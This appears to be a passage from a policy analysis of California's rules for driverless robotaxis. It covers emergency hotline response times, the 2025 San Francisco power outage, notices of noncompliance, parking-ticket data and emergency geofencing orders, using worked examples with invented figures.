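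California's rule requires enough staff "to ensure" an answer within 30 seconds, but sets no percentage of calls that a company must answer in time. On a literal reading, a company that answers one call in twenty late is in breach. Two more operators would cut the share of late calls to about 0.3%, so on an ordinary day a company can get close to full compliance at modest cost.

Suppose an earthquake or a power cut raises the number of calls to 300 an hour. Five operators can clear only 50, so the queue grows by 250 an hour while the surge lasts. Someone who calls ten minutes after it begins will find nearly 40 people waiting and be on hold for about 45 minutes. The formula no longer gives an answer, because it works only if the operators can eventually catch up.

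The company would need 39 operators to bring the share of late answers back below 5%. It is unlikely to keep 34 extra people on duty every night for an emergency that may come once a year. More realistic options are to train other staff to take emergency calls at short notice, or to prevent the surge.

The California rules do not specify a ratio of operators to cars. A company must describe how it calculates how many assistants it needs at a given time, but the rule does not require it to plan for a citywide emergency.

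### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. Many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 taxis in the city stopped in the road, and the company suspended service that evening.

City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Officials cited the company's own data, which showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The fleet had about 1,000 cars, so some must have stopped more than once.

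Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that dispatchers had called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* and The Voice of San Francisco reported that one member of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold. That is more than 100 times the limit that took effect in California the following July.

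Mayor Daniel Lurie could reach Waymo faster by texting its chief executive. At 5:46 p.m. he texted about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, and he kept sending locations for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). A mayor can do this only once or twice, and a fire captain is unlikely to have the chief executive's number.

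As a result of the delays, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The true number may be higher. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, San Francisco's emergency, fire and police departments acknowledged that their records could not fully show how the cars had affected their work.

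Thirty-one calls should not overwhelm a hotline, since the five operators in the example above could clear them in under an hour. The surge in demand came mainly from the cars. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said a spike in requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses to both the cars and the hotline. Briefly's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*, a summary of local reporting, gives a plausible mechanism. When the traffic lights went dark, the software prompted cars to request human confirmation of what to do at each junction. The prompts dated from the early days of the service, when far fewer cars would have been making such requests.

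On that account, a safety feature caused much of the congestion. Asking a human is sensible when one car meets one broken traffic light, but when hundreds of cars meet hundreds of broken lights, each request makes every other car wait longer, and a waiting car may block the next one. It would be better to let the software handle junctions with broken lights itself, as human drivers have to, than to hire more operators, which would leave the cause in place.

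California's new rules would have helped only partly. They require a dedicated emergency line but not dedicated staff, so the same people may answer police calls and help stranded cars. A separate team, or software that puts emergency calls first, could have handled 31 calls even that night. The rules also require companies to plan for a failed connection, which might have shortened the stoppages.

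The next surge in requests for help could be larger. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If each car sends requests as often as before and the company does not hire in proportion, its operators will fall behind sooner.

### Moving cars by hand

When nobody answers, police officers and firefighters have to clear the road themselves. At the San Francisco hearing, they described struggling to move the stalled cars. SFCTA reported that city officials and Waymo agreed the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

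The problem also occurs outside power cuts. Officer.com's *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links to two cases elsewhere. In Nashville, a police officer moved a Waymo that was blocking a junction in the city centre. In Austin, a bystander filmed a Waymo in the way of an ambulance and other emergency vehicles after a gunman killed three people outside a bar.

An officer who moves a car manually is doing the company's work at public expense, and during a shooting or a fire no officer may be free to do it. Under Waymo's procedure, the officer also cannot use the controls until someone at Waymo answers the call and authorises manual mode. If Waymo cannot be reached in an emergency, its guide allows responders to move the car by whatever means are appropriate, though this will probably damage the sensors.

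Letting officers help remove the vehicle makes some sense because they are often already at the scene, and a roadside crew stuck in the same gridlock could take far longer to arrive. But if officers do this for free, the company has less reason to pay for its own crews. Charging the company for each removal would give it a reason to send someone, while still letting officers act when lives are at risk.

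### Where the operators work

In 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts opened an inquiry into the companies' remote operators, including staff who work abroad. The California DMV's 2024 draft rules would have required every remote operator to be physically in the state, but the adopted sections on remote drivers and assistants contain no such requirement.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposed the draft rule. It argued that the rule had no apparent safety benefit, because operators in other states would not have slower connections. It also argued that the rule would discourage companies based elsewhere from coming to California, and that companies could not expand nationally if every state did the same. The Alliance thought the rule might also violate the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which courts have read as limiting states' power to burden interstate trade.

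The industry is largely right about connection speed for assistants. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to an operator 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay makes no difference to a telephone call or to advice about a route. It matters more for a remote driver, because a car at 25 miles an hour covers nearly four feet in that time, and real networks add more delay. A rule about measured delay would address this better than a rule about location. California already requires companies to report the average and maximum delay between car and assistant.

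Distance between operators and vehicles can even be an advantage. An earthquake that stops taxis in San Francisco could also cut off a call centre in Oakland, while operators in Arizona would still have power.

The stronger case for nearby staff is legal. A remote operator has to obey a California officer's commands during a traffic stop, but the state would find it very hard to punish or even question an operator on another continent. It could still act against the company's permit, which may be enough when the company is at fault but is a clumsy way to deal with one operator who ignores an order. Local knowledge also matters, because an operator who has never seen a California fire scene may misunderstand what a fire captain is asking for, although training could correct that.

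The Alliance's best arguments are against fifty separate state rules. They would have little force against a single federal requirement that operators work in the United States, because one national standard would not force companies to open a centre in every state, and the Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate trade. Justifying such a requirement would still take some evidence that operators abroad perform worse, starting with data on response times and errors by location.

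### A traffic break on Interstate 280

A remote operator is little help when an officer's order must take effect within seconds. In November 2026 the California Highway Patrol closed lanes on Interstate 280, south of San Francisco, to clear debris. It used a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic and hold it behind them. A driverless Waymo reached the stopped traffic and searched for a route around it.

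Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, dated the incident to 6 November and described a passenger's video in which the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane. Maxwell, using a video that a television station posted the following Tuesday, gave a more alarming account in which the car sped past other traffic and came dangerously close to a patrol car. Nobody was hurt.

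In a traffic break, police give the order through the position of their cars. Most drivers understand that they should not pass through a gap beside a patrol car, but software may treat the gap as a clear lane. The stop procedures in the companies' plans mostly cover cases where the police car is behind the taxi. Waymo does claim that its cars yield to emergency vehicles "no matter which direction they are headed", but on this occasion the car yielded only after officers had blocked its way.

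The 30-second rule could not have helped much, because an officer holding back several lanes of traffic has no free hand to use a phone. Tesla recommends boxing the vehicle in when nobody answers, and the patrol cars did roughly that.

Later that month the DMV ordered Waymo to suspend all freeway service because of the incident, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. The department had already barred the company's cars from the state's freeways once, after some drove through roadworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In both cases, people had used cones or patrol cars to change the rules of the road, and the software had to detect the change without anyone calling the company.

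## Citing a driverless vehicle for a traffic violation

An officer who manages to stop a driverless car still has to deal with the violation. Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of them. They stopped it and found a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat. Hussain's *What happened when Bay Area police pulled over a Waymo* quotes the department's comment that it was "a first for both officers".

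The officers wrote no ticket because, as the department joked online, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". They reported the "glitch" to Waymo and hoped that the company would reprogram its cars. San Bruno sergeant Scott Smithmatungol explained that police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation (an offence committed while driving), but could leave a parking ticket with the vehicle (Newsday, 2025). The department's post drew more than 500 comments, many from people outraged that police had not ticketed the company.

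### How the notice came about

California had already passed a law to close this gap, Assembly Bill 1777, but it was not yet in force. Assemblymember Phil Ting wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024. Police1, a news site for police officers, described it as partly a response to incidents in San Francisco in which driverless cars had disrupted traffic, interfered with emergency crews and caused injuries. The city's fire department supported the bill. According to Hawkins in *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law*, Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 3061, that would have made driverless car companies report more data.

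AB 1777 created the notice of noncompliance, which police could use from July 2026, and left the DMV to settle the details. When the San Bruno officers made their stop, the DMV was still deciding what penalties might follow.

In a June 2025 letter to the California DMV, San Francisco's transport agency observed that the notice would replace the fines and penalty points that human drivers face, and asked the department to make a notice as easy to issue as an ordinary ticket (SFMTA, 2025). The DMV revised its proposal that December and adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. It announced that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations, but that word overstates the notice's effect, since it involves no court date, promise to appear, fine or points.

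### What the officer records

Section 228.42 of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a peace officer to issue a notice on form OL 325 after observing an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or of a local traffic ordinance made under it. The officer must record the alleged violation, the date, time and location, and the plate number, and must confirm that the automated system was engaged.

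Confirming that the system was engaged can be difficult. An empty driver's seat doesn't prove it, because a remote driver may have been steering, which an officer cannot see from the kerb. If someone is in the driver's seat, as in a test car, the officer has to decide whether to send a notice to the manufacturer or ticket the driver, and the regulation provides no test for choosing. The DMV requires an indicator inside the cabin, but SFMTA pointed out that the system's status during the stop may differ from its status at the time of the violation. The officer can ask the driver or the remote operator, but both have an interest in the answer. The car's data could settle the matter, but only after the officer has chosen which form to issue.

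San Francisco also wanted OL 325 to resemble the TR-130, an existing ticket form with check boxes that an officer can complete on a handheld device. Even after some changes, the new form relied mainly on a written narrative. In December, SFMTA (2025) warned in a second letter that officers might have to return to the station to write the narrative. An officer near the end of a shift would then have a reason not to cite a minor violation.

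### Where the notice goes

After a traffic stop, the officer states their name and department, gives the reason for the stop, and puts the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, a location listed in the company's first responder interaction plan. If an employee has come to the scene, the officer can hand them the notice. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, adds that the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming.

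SFMTA objected that if the papers are in a locked compartment, the officer has to wait for remote staff to open it. The agency would have preferred a method that did not require getting into the car. Paper left with a driverless car also has no effect until somebody finds it. In November 2026, Maxwell described a Waymo driving through San Francisco with a parking ticket still attached to its windscreen.

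If the officer does not stop the car, perhaps because it did not pull over or the officer was busy, the officer has 72 hours to send one copy of the notice to the manufacturer, at the address in its plan, and another to the DMV. San Francisco asked whether the DMV would identify the manufacturer for an officer who had only a plate number. It also complained that cities would have to pay for processing the notices while the DMV received all the regulatory fees.

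The regulation requires officers to send the DMV a copy of the notice only when they did not stop the vehicle. After a stop, the DMV depends on the accused company to pass the notice on. According to the memo, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that reports late, but it can enforce that deadline only if it learns that the notice exists. Having officers send a copy in every case would fix this with little extra work.

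### One violation on the clock

Suppose a driverless taxi makes an illegal U-turn at 11 p.m. on a Friday. In one version, an officer stops it and leaves a notice in the glovebox at 11:15, and depot staff find it at 5 a.m. In the other, the officer is directing traffic and cannot stop the car, so the officer sends the notice at the last permitted moment.

| Step | Officer stops the car | Officer does not stop the car |
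|---|---|---|
| Company receives the notice | Friday, 11:15 p.m., or Saturday, 5 a.m. | Monday, 11 p.m. |
| Company's report to the DMV is due | Monday, 11:15 p.m., or Tuesday, 5 a.m. | Thursday, 11 p.m. |
| The same report is due, with priority review | Saturday, 11:15 p.m., or Sunday, 5 a.m. | Tuesday, 11 p.m. |

The manufacturer's 72 hours run from "receipt", but section 228.42 does not define when a company receives a notice left in its own car, so the stop has two possible timetables. The UK avoids this ambiguity with a rule on when a company has received a notice. A California officer can at least make it harder for the company to claim that it did not know by telling the remote operator about the notice.

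An officer can mark the notice for priority review if the car's driving reasonably seemed to present a danger or a risk of injury to others. A U-turn into the path of a cyclist would qualify, but one on an empty street probably would not. The mark shortens the manufacturer's deadline to 24 hours, but the officer still has 72 hours to send a notice when there was no stop.

The DMV can then demand the car's sensor data, its speed, and the software's steering and braking commands. It can also ask for camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking, and for audio and video of the whole stop. This evidence could show, for example, whether the software misread a sign or never detected it.

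The DMV can also send the company a separate request, called a preliminary information notice, asking it to identify every incident of the same type, the software version involved, and what it has done to prevent another. The answers could help the DMV estimate how often the whole fleet makes the mistake that one officer saw. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a "reasonable time", which the DMV can shorten if it believes there may be an imminent hazard. The regulation gives running a red light as an example of driving that might justify a faster answer. Section 228.42 sets no deadline for the DMV to decide what to do about the notice.

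These time limits are reasonable for investigating one car but long for a fleet. Waymo operates more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). In 72 hours, 1,200 cars with the same fault could spend up to 86,400 hours on the road in total.

### A notice without a fine

*California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, June 2026) described the notices as mirroring the consequences for human drivers, but they carry no fine and threaten only the company's permit. Section 228.42 does not specify how many notices, or how serious a violation, should trigger action.

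The department can limit a company's fleet size, service area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, without taking its permit away. SFMTA welcomed these powers as a way to deal with problems too small to justify a suspension. But the regulation does not specify whether a company's fifth notice for the same illegal turn will lead to any action.

Because a notice carries no fine, it also leads to no trial. Section 228.42 gives a company no hearing to dispute a notice, although the company can get one if the DMV moves to suspend or revoke its permit. Until then, each notice is an officer's allegation that no court has reviewed, so a company's total may include some notices issued in error.

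California has since chosen fines for one kind of conduct. From 2028, SB 1246 will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The provision sets no penalty for shorter obstructions.

### What happened with parking tickets

Parking tickets don't require a driver, because they attach to the vehicle and the owner pays. San Francisco has issued Waymo thousands of them, so they are the best available evidence of how a robotaxi company responds to small fines.

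City records obtained by Gazetteer SF show that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, for a total of 8,309 tickets and $957,008 in fines. In all of 2024, Waymo received 589 tickets and $65,065 in fines.

A larger fleet probably explains only part of the increase in Waymo's parking tickets, although Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) attributes the increase to fleet size. The weekly average rose roughly 80%, from 80 tickets in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew by only about half between August 2025 and September 2026, from just over 800 cars to just over 1,200. Each car may have been making more trips, or the city may have been checking more often. Either way, there is no sign that the fines reduced illegal parking.

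The low cost of tickets may explain why. The average ticket was about $115, so at the 2026 rate Waymo was paying around $14 a week for each car in its Bay Area fleet. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted by Electrek, said the price of a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". The company says it pays its tickets like any other driver and is working with the city to improve.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, defends Waymo. He argues that the cars are mostly stopping for passengers and that legal kerb space is so scarce that they would otherwise have to stop too far away. He adds that human taxi drivers face the same difficulty, and that the city could help by converting some private parking into pick-up bays.

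But the tickets are concentrated in a few places. Waymo received 577 at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another two blocks away, and 288 on a short stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District. Together these make up 15% of the total. Waymo could tell its cars to avoid those spots, though some passengers would have to walk farther. Monthly figures for the three places would show whether it has tried. If it has not, it is accepting the tickets in exchange for convenient stopping places.

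### How many notices have police issued?

No count of the notices issued since July 2026 appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which police forces use them, for which violations, or whether the DMV has acted on any. Section 228.42 requires manufacturers to report each notice to the DMV but does not require the DMV to publish them. In December 2025, SFMTA expressed concern that the DMV was moving away from its practice of publishing data about driverless cars.

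The best-known violation since the rules took effect may not have led to a notice. Millions of people watched the video of the Waymo at the Interstate 280 traffic break, but Potter noted eleven days later that no citation had been reported. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving anyway, from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The regulations let the department question a company after a credible report from the public or on "publicly accessible platforms", so a popular video can start an inquiry without a notice from an officer. The notice is more useful for violations that nobody films, which the public also cannot count.

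### Texas, Arizona and Georgia

According to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, police in Texas and Arizona can choose to ticket or warn a robotaxi company, just as they can with a human driver. There seems to be no public information on how often officers in either state choose a ticket for a moving violation, or on what police do in Georgia, where Waymo carries passengers in Atlanta.

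Austin issued Waymo's cars 83 parking tickets worth $9,325 between the company's arrival in 2024 and July 2026, according to figures obtained by the Wall Street Journal and summarised in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. The largest, for $519, was for using a space reserved for disabled drivers. By 15 July Waymo had paid $7,433 of the total. A spokesperson said the company did not expect to be treated differently from anyone else over tickets.

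In January 2025, Austin police had a Waymo towed after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing. Towing deals with the danger directly and does not depend on the company's cooperation or the size of a fine. However, it works only on a stopped car, so it would not have helped with the U-turn in San Bruno.

### Would a fine change how the cars drive?

The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, argued that California's law "creates unequal enforcement" because police can cite or charge a human driver, while companies only receive notices. This fairness complaint is hard to answer, because a taxi driver and a robotaxi can make the same illegal turn and only the taxi driver would pay a fine.

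It is less clear that an ordinary fine would make the cars drive better. If a fault causes *n* violations a year, police ticket a share *p* of them, and each ticket costs *F*, the company expects to pay *n* × *p* × *F* a year in fines. On financial grounds alone, it will fix the fault only if these fines exceed the cost of fixing it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a software fault causes 1,000 illegal U-turns a year and police ticket one in a hundred. At $250 a ticket, the company pays $2,500 a year. If correcting the fault costs $50,000, the company would need 20 years to recover that in avoided fines. For the correction to save money within a year, each ticket would have to cost more than $5,000.

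Ten notices without a fine could have more effect. If they raised the chance of a permit restriction by one percentage point, and the restriction would cost the company $10 million, the expected loss would be $100,000, enough to pay for the correction twice. But if the company believes the DMV won't act on the notices, the loss it expects is zero. Publishing a threshold, such as the number of notices for the same violation that would trigger a formal review, would make the threat more believable without any new fine.

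Defenders of the notice can reply that correction matters more than punishment, because one software change can improve every car in the fleet. The San Bruno officers hoped for such a change when they called Waymo. The company learns from a notice that its software allowed a manoeuvre that a police officer considered illegal.

The reply assumes that the company can find a correction that works, but Waymo's record in roadworks calls that into question. Nearly 4,000 of its robotaxis were recalled in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Three Waymos later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Paoletto quotes the DMV's finding of "recurring incursions", which had continued despite corrective measures.

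Waymo already had strong reasons to solve that problem, since it stood to lose its freeway service. Fines of a few hundred dollars per violation would have added almost no incentive. Fines are most likely to help where the company could comply but finds it cheaper or more convenient not to. Illegal stopping near Fisherman's Wharf is one example, because Waymo knows where it happens and could prevent much of it by changing where its cars stop. A fine that rose each time a fleet repeated the same violation would suit such violations better than a flat fine.

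### What data would decide it

The most useful figures would be the number of notices for each type of violation, by company, month and software version, along with miles driven and the dates of any corrections. If a company's notices for illegal U-turns per million miles fell soon after it first received them and stayed low, defenders of the notice would have good evidence that it works. If the rate fell only after the DMV threatened the company's permit, critics would be right that a notice alone achieves little.

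The DMV already receives much of this. Companies must report their mileage every quarter, but the regulation does not require them to break the mileage down by place. San Francisco had asked for separate figures for each county and large city. Without them, a problem on San Francisco's crowded streets could go unnoticed because the statewide rate also includes millions of easier miles driven elsewhere.

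Another weakness of counting notices is that the number could fall because officers had stopped using the form. Cameras would provide a check that does not depend on how busy the police are. SFMTA twice proposed that manufacturers report every citation from a red-light, speed or bus-lane camera to the DMV, but section 228.42 covers only violations that an officer observes. The proposal would take little extra work to adopt, because the companies already receive these citations.

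A comparison of California with Texas and Arizona, where tickets carry fines, could find no difference even if fines work well. If a company runs the same software in all three states, a correction prompted by a fine in Austin will also change how its cars drive in San Francisco.

It would be better to compare the same cars before and after a penalty changes, which SB 1246 will make possible in 2028. Obstructions of emergency responders will then carry a fine only if they last more than 30 minutes. If fines influence companies, these long obstructions should become rarer, and an unusual number may end just before 30 minutes. However, the same law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from that year, which could shorten obstructions regardless of the fines.

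## Ordering vehicles out of an emergency zone

A fine for blocking a fire engine comes after the engine has lost time, so the officer commanding a fire would rather a driverless car had never entered the street. Human drivers usually keep away because they see smoke, flashing lights or a firefighter waving them off, but a driverless car's software may miss those cues, and the commander can't spare a firefighter for every approach road. Since July 2026, officials in California have been able to send an emergency geofencing message, which requires a company to direct its whole fleet away from the area.

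### How driverless cars get in the way

San Francisco complained about the problem well before the state acted. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the state utilities commission to refuse Waymo permission to run a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), described a series of 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic or driving erratically. Unplanned stops in traffic lanes seemed to last from minutes to hours. The reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night when few people were around. Later that year a car run by Cruise, which has since lost its driverless permits, collided with a fire engine, and one passenger went to hospital.

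By July 2026 the San Francisco Fire Department had 31 internal reports about driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A fire officer writes each report, and a deputy chief collects them and meets with the companies. Mariano Elias of the department said engines had ended up "nose to nose" with Waymos that detected the siren and stopped. This leaves the engine stuck on a narrow road, though stopping is sensible on a wide one. Crews drive around the car if they can, or scan a code on it to report the problem. Elias said scanning the code works only some of the time.

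Thirty-one reports over several years is a small number for a city with hundreds of these cars, but a crew that loses 20 seconds squeezing past one may not report it. Elias did not break the reports down by year or length of delay.

Cars have also driven into active emergency scenes. A Waymo drove through a police scene in Los Angeles in December 2025. Carscoops' *Firefighters Had To Cone Off The Fire After Amazon's Robotaxi Drove Right* (2026) reports that a Zoox taxi entered a fire scene, which firefighters then had to cone off. The union SEIU, which sponsored California's SB 1246, told legislators that cars had driven over fire hoses. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

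In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, said it had found a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). It wanted the companies to make changes by the end of that month, according to KFYI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

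A geofencing message could prevent some of this interference by keeping out cars that are still several streets from the scene. It does little about a car that has already stalled across the road, and it helps an engine on its way to a fire only if the zone includes the engine's route.

### Sending a message

Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, on FindLaw, lets dispatchers, police officers and first responders send these messages, and its list of officials is open-ended. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the bill will add traffic control and parking enforcement staff to the definition of an emergency response official from July 2028. It is not clear whether this will let them send the messages.

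An agency should enrol before it needs to send anything. An official notifies the company that the agency wishes to begin issuing messages, and the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the information needed to send them. An agency that gave notice on 1 July 2026, when the power took effect, might have waited until the middle of August. Agencies have to repeat the process with each company.

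The section does not clearly require enrolment before an official can use the power. It allows an official to issue a message and defines a message as using "commonly available communication methods". A dispatcher in a town that had never enrolled could therefore argue that calling the company's emergency line with an address had started the two-minute clock. The company might disagree, so it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

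There must also be an emergency, which the section defines as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action". A gas leak qualifies. A fireworks display probably does not unless something goes wrong, because it is scheduled in advance. That limits the power's use for crowd control. On the Fourth of July in 2026, several Waymos in San Francisco ran out of battery and had to be towed to clear the traffic, but the holiday itself would not have counted as an unexpected occurrence.

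The message has to identify a location and give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. Suppose a warehouse catches fire at 9 p.m. The dispatcher names the nearest junction, asks for two blocks in every direction, and sets a duration of 90 minutes. The company must issue its direction by 9:02, probably by marking the area on the map its cars use to plan their routes, so that cars inside the area plan a route out and the others go around it.

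The dispatcher was wise to specify two blocks. The section lets an official identify the location by a street address, a junction or coordinates, all of which may describe a single point, but the order is to leave or avoid an area. If the official gives only an address, somebody at the company has to decide how many streets the order covers, and two companies may decide differently.

A shared format would avoid this. The Common Alerting Protocol, which US agencies already use for public warnings, has fields for a circle or polygon and for an expiry time. California does not require it and accepts any "reasonable and customary" way of identifying a location.

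The warehouse zone expires at 10:30 unless an official extends it. The law sets no limit on extensions. Under the California DMV's first draft of the rules (2025), the area would instead have stayed closed until the agency that closed it allowed travel to resume. A fire commander would probably prefer the draft, since a busy dispatcher who forgets to extend the zone may let cars return while the warehouse is still burning. But under the draft, an agency that forgot to lift a ban could have kept cars out of the neighbourhood for days. An automatic reminder from the company ten minutes before expiry would remove most of the risk under the current rule.

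### An order in two minutes, not an empty street

Section 38751 requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message. The time limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. A summary of an earlier version of the bill, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, said the company would have to direct a vehicle "to leave or avoid the area within 2 minutes", which could also mean that the car had to be gone by then. The final text removes the ambiguity by putting "Within two minutes" at the start of the sentence. The California DMV (2026) later brought its own rules into line by deleting its draft's ban on operating in the area.

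Press coverage has often described a stronger rule. GB News' *Self-driving cars to face fines for breaking road rules in fresh crackdown* reported that companies must ensure vehicles leave within two minutes. The Sierra Daily News described the cars as "not permitted to enter" the area. Autonomous Vehicle International was closer to the actual rule, reporting that manufacturers must "direct their fleets to leave". A fire captain who expects an empty street after two minutes may run a hose across a road that a robotaxi is still using.

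The weaker duty is defensible because a company can control when it sends an instruction but can't guarantee that a car will get out of a traffic jam in two minutes. However, section 38751 does not require the company to acknowledge the official's message, report when the last car left or identify any car that is stuck. Companies must already monitor the location and status of their driverless cars, so a short report back to the dispatcher would take little extra work, and the commander would know which streets to check.

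Enforcement of the geofencing duty is also weaker than for the emergency telephone line. Under section 38751, the California DMV may not renew a permit or approve an expansion of where or when the cars operate unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies with the rules on telephone lines, voice devices and override systems. That condition does not cover geofencing. Under its own regulations, the DMV can still restrict, suspend or revoke a permit for breach of any deployment rule, normally after 30 days' written notice, or immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

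The DMV may find it hard to act on its warning about permits, quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, against a company that sent its direction on time. The DMV would probably have to show that the car's behaviour posed an unreasonable risk.

### How far a car travels before the order

A car keeps driving normally until the company's direction reaches it. The table gives the distance it covers during different delays. Ten seconds is a guess at what an automated relay might achieve, two minutes is the legal limit, and five minutes allows for an official who has to contact several companies.

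| Average speed | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mph, typical of stop-and-go traffic | 180 feet | 0.4 miles | 1 mile |
| 25 mph | 370 feet | 0.8 miles | 2.1 miles |
| 35 mph | 510 feet | 1.2 miles | 2.9 miles |

A car going 25 miles an hour can enter the zone before the company has to act, even if it is 0.8 miles from the edge when the message arrives.

The number of cars that do so depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 driverless cars are spread evenly over a city of 50 square miles and moving at an average of 12 miles an hour. There are then 10 cars per square mile, and a circular zone with a radius of a quarter of a mile contains about two of them at any moment. If the cars are heading in random directions, the number entering the zone each hour is:

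2 × *r* × *n* × *v*

where *r* is the radius of the zone, *n* is the number of cars per square mile, and *v* is their average speed. Here the result is 2 × 0.25 × 10 × 12 = 60, or one car a minute. The commander can expect two cars to be in the zone at the start and two more to arrive during the two minutes, although about as many will leave by chance. With a ten-second relay, only about one such fire in six would see another car arrive before the direction went out. A fleet five times as large would multiply all these figures by five.

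Sending the message sooner works better than drawing a larger zone, because no car responds to the boundary until it receives the direction. If a fire engine takes five minutes to arrive and the dispatcher sends the message as the engine sets off, the company must issue its direction at least three minutes before the crew gets there. Some early messages will be false alarms, but a false alarm causes only a few detours. Companies could also relay messages faster than the law requires, although they need some of the allowed time to check that a message is not forged.

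### What can go wrong

**Lost connections.** The company has two minutes from receiving the message to issue its direction, so if a network failure blocks the message, the two minutes never start. Even if the company issues its direction on time, a car that is offline will keep driving. The DMV's rule on lost connections does not specify that the car must stop or keep clear of emergencies.

A typing error in a zone's coordinates could close the wrong neighbourhood and leave the streets around the fire open to traffic. Even a correct zone can do harm if every car detours onto the street that the next fire engine needs. The dispatcher may not know which way the cars will go, so the company should warn them if the zone will push a lot of traffic onto one road.

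The direction is to "leave or avoid" the emergency zone, but a car already inside may have a hose in front of it and a fire engine behind. Trying to leave could be more dangerous than parking at the kerb. Officials can deal with such a car over the emergency telephone line or the voice device, but doing so may take time.

In August 2025, a driverless car was stranded beside a grass fire near Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. A company might escape SB 1246's penalty in a similar case because the delay would be right at the bill's 30-minute threshold. The Assembly committee's June analysis describes a stricter version, with a $10,000 penalty for an obstruction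 that interfered with emergency operations and no mention of a 30-minute minimum.

A large zone could trap many cars at once, and each may signal a remote operator for help. From July 2028, SB 1246 will require companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. In a fleetwide failure, they will also have to tell local dispatchers where their vehicles are and send technicians to any they cannot recover remotely.

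Section 38751 does not mention passengers. A passenger travelling to an address inside the zone can get out at the edge, which is inconvenient but safe. It is harder to provide for someone inside who needs a ride out. If a wildfire is approaching, a company that obeys the message will stop sending cars to people who may have no other transport. The commander could draw the zone so that a pick-up point lies outside it, but would have to think of this in time.

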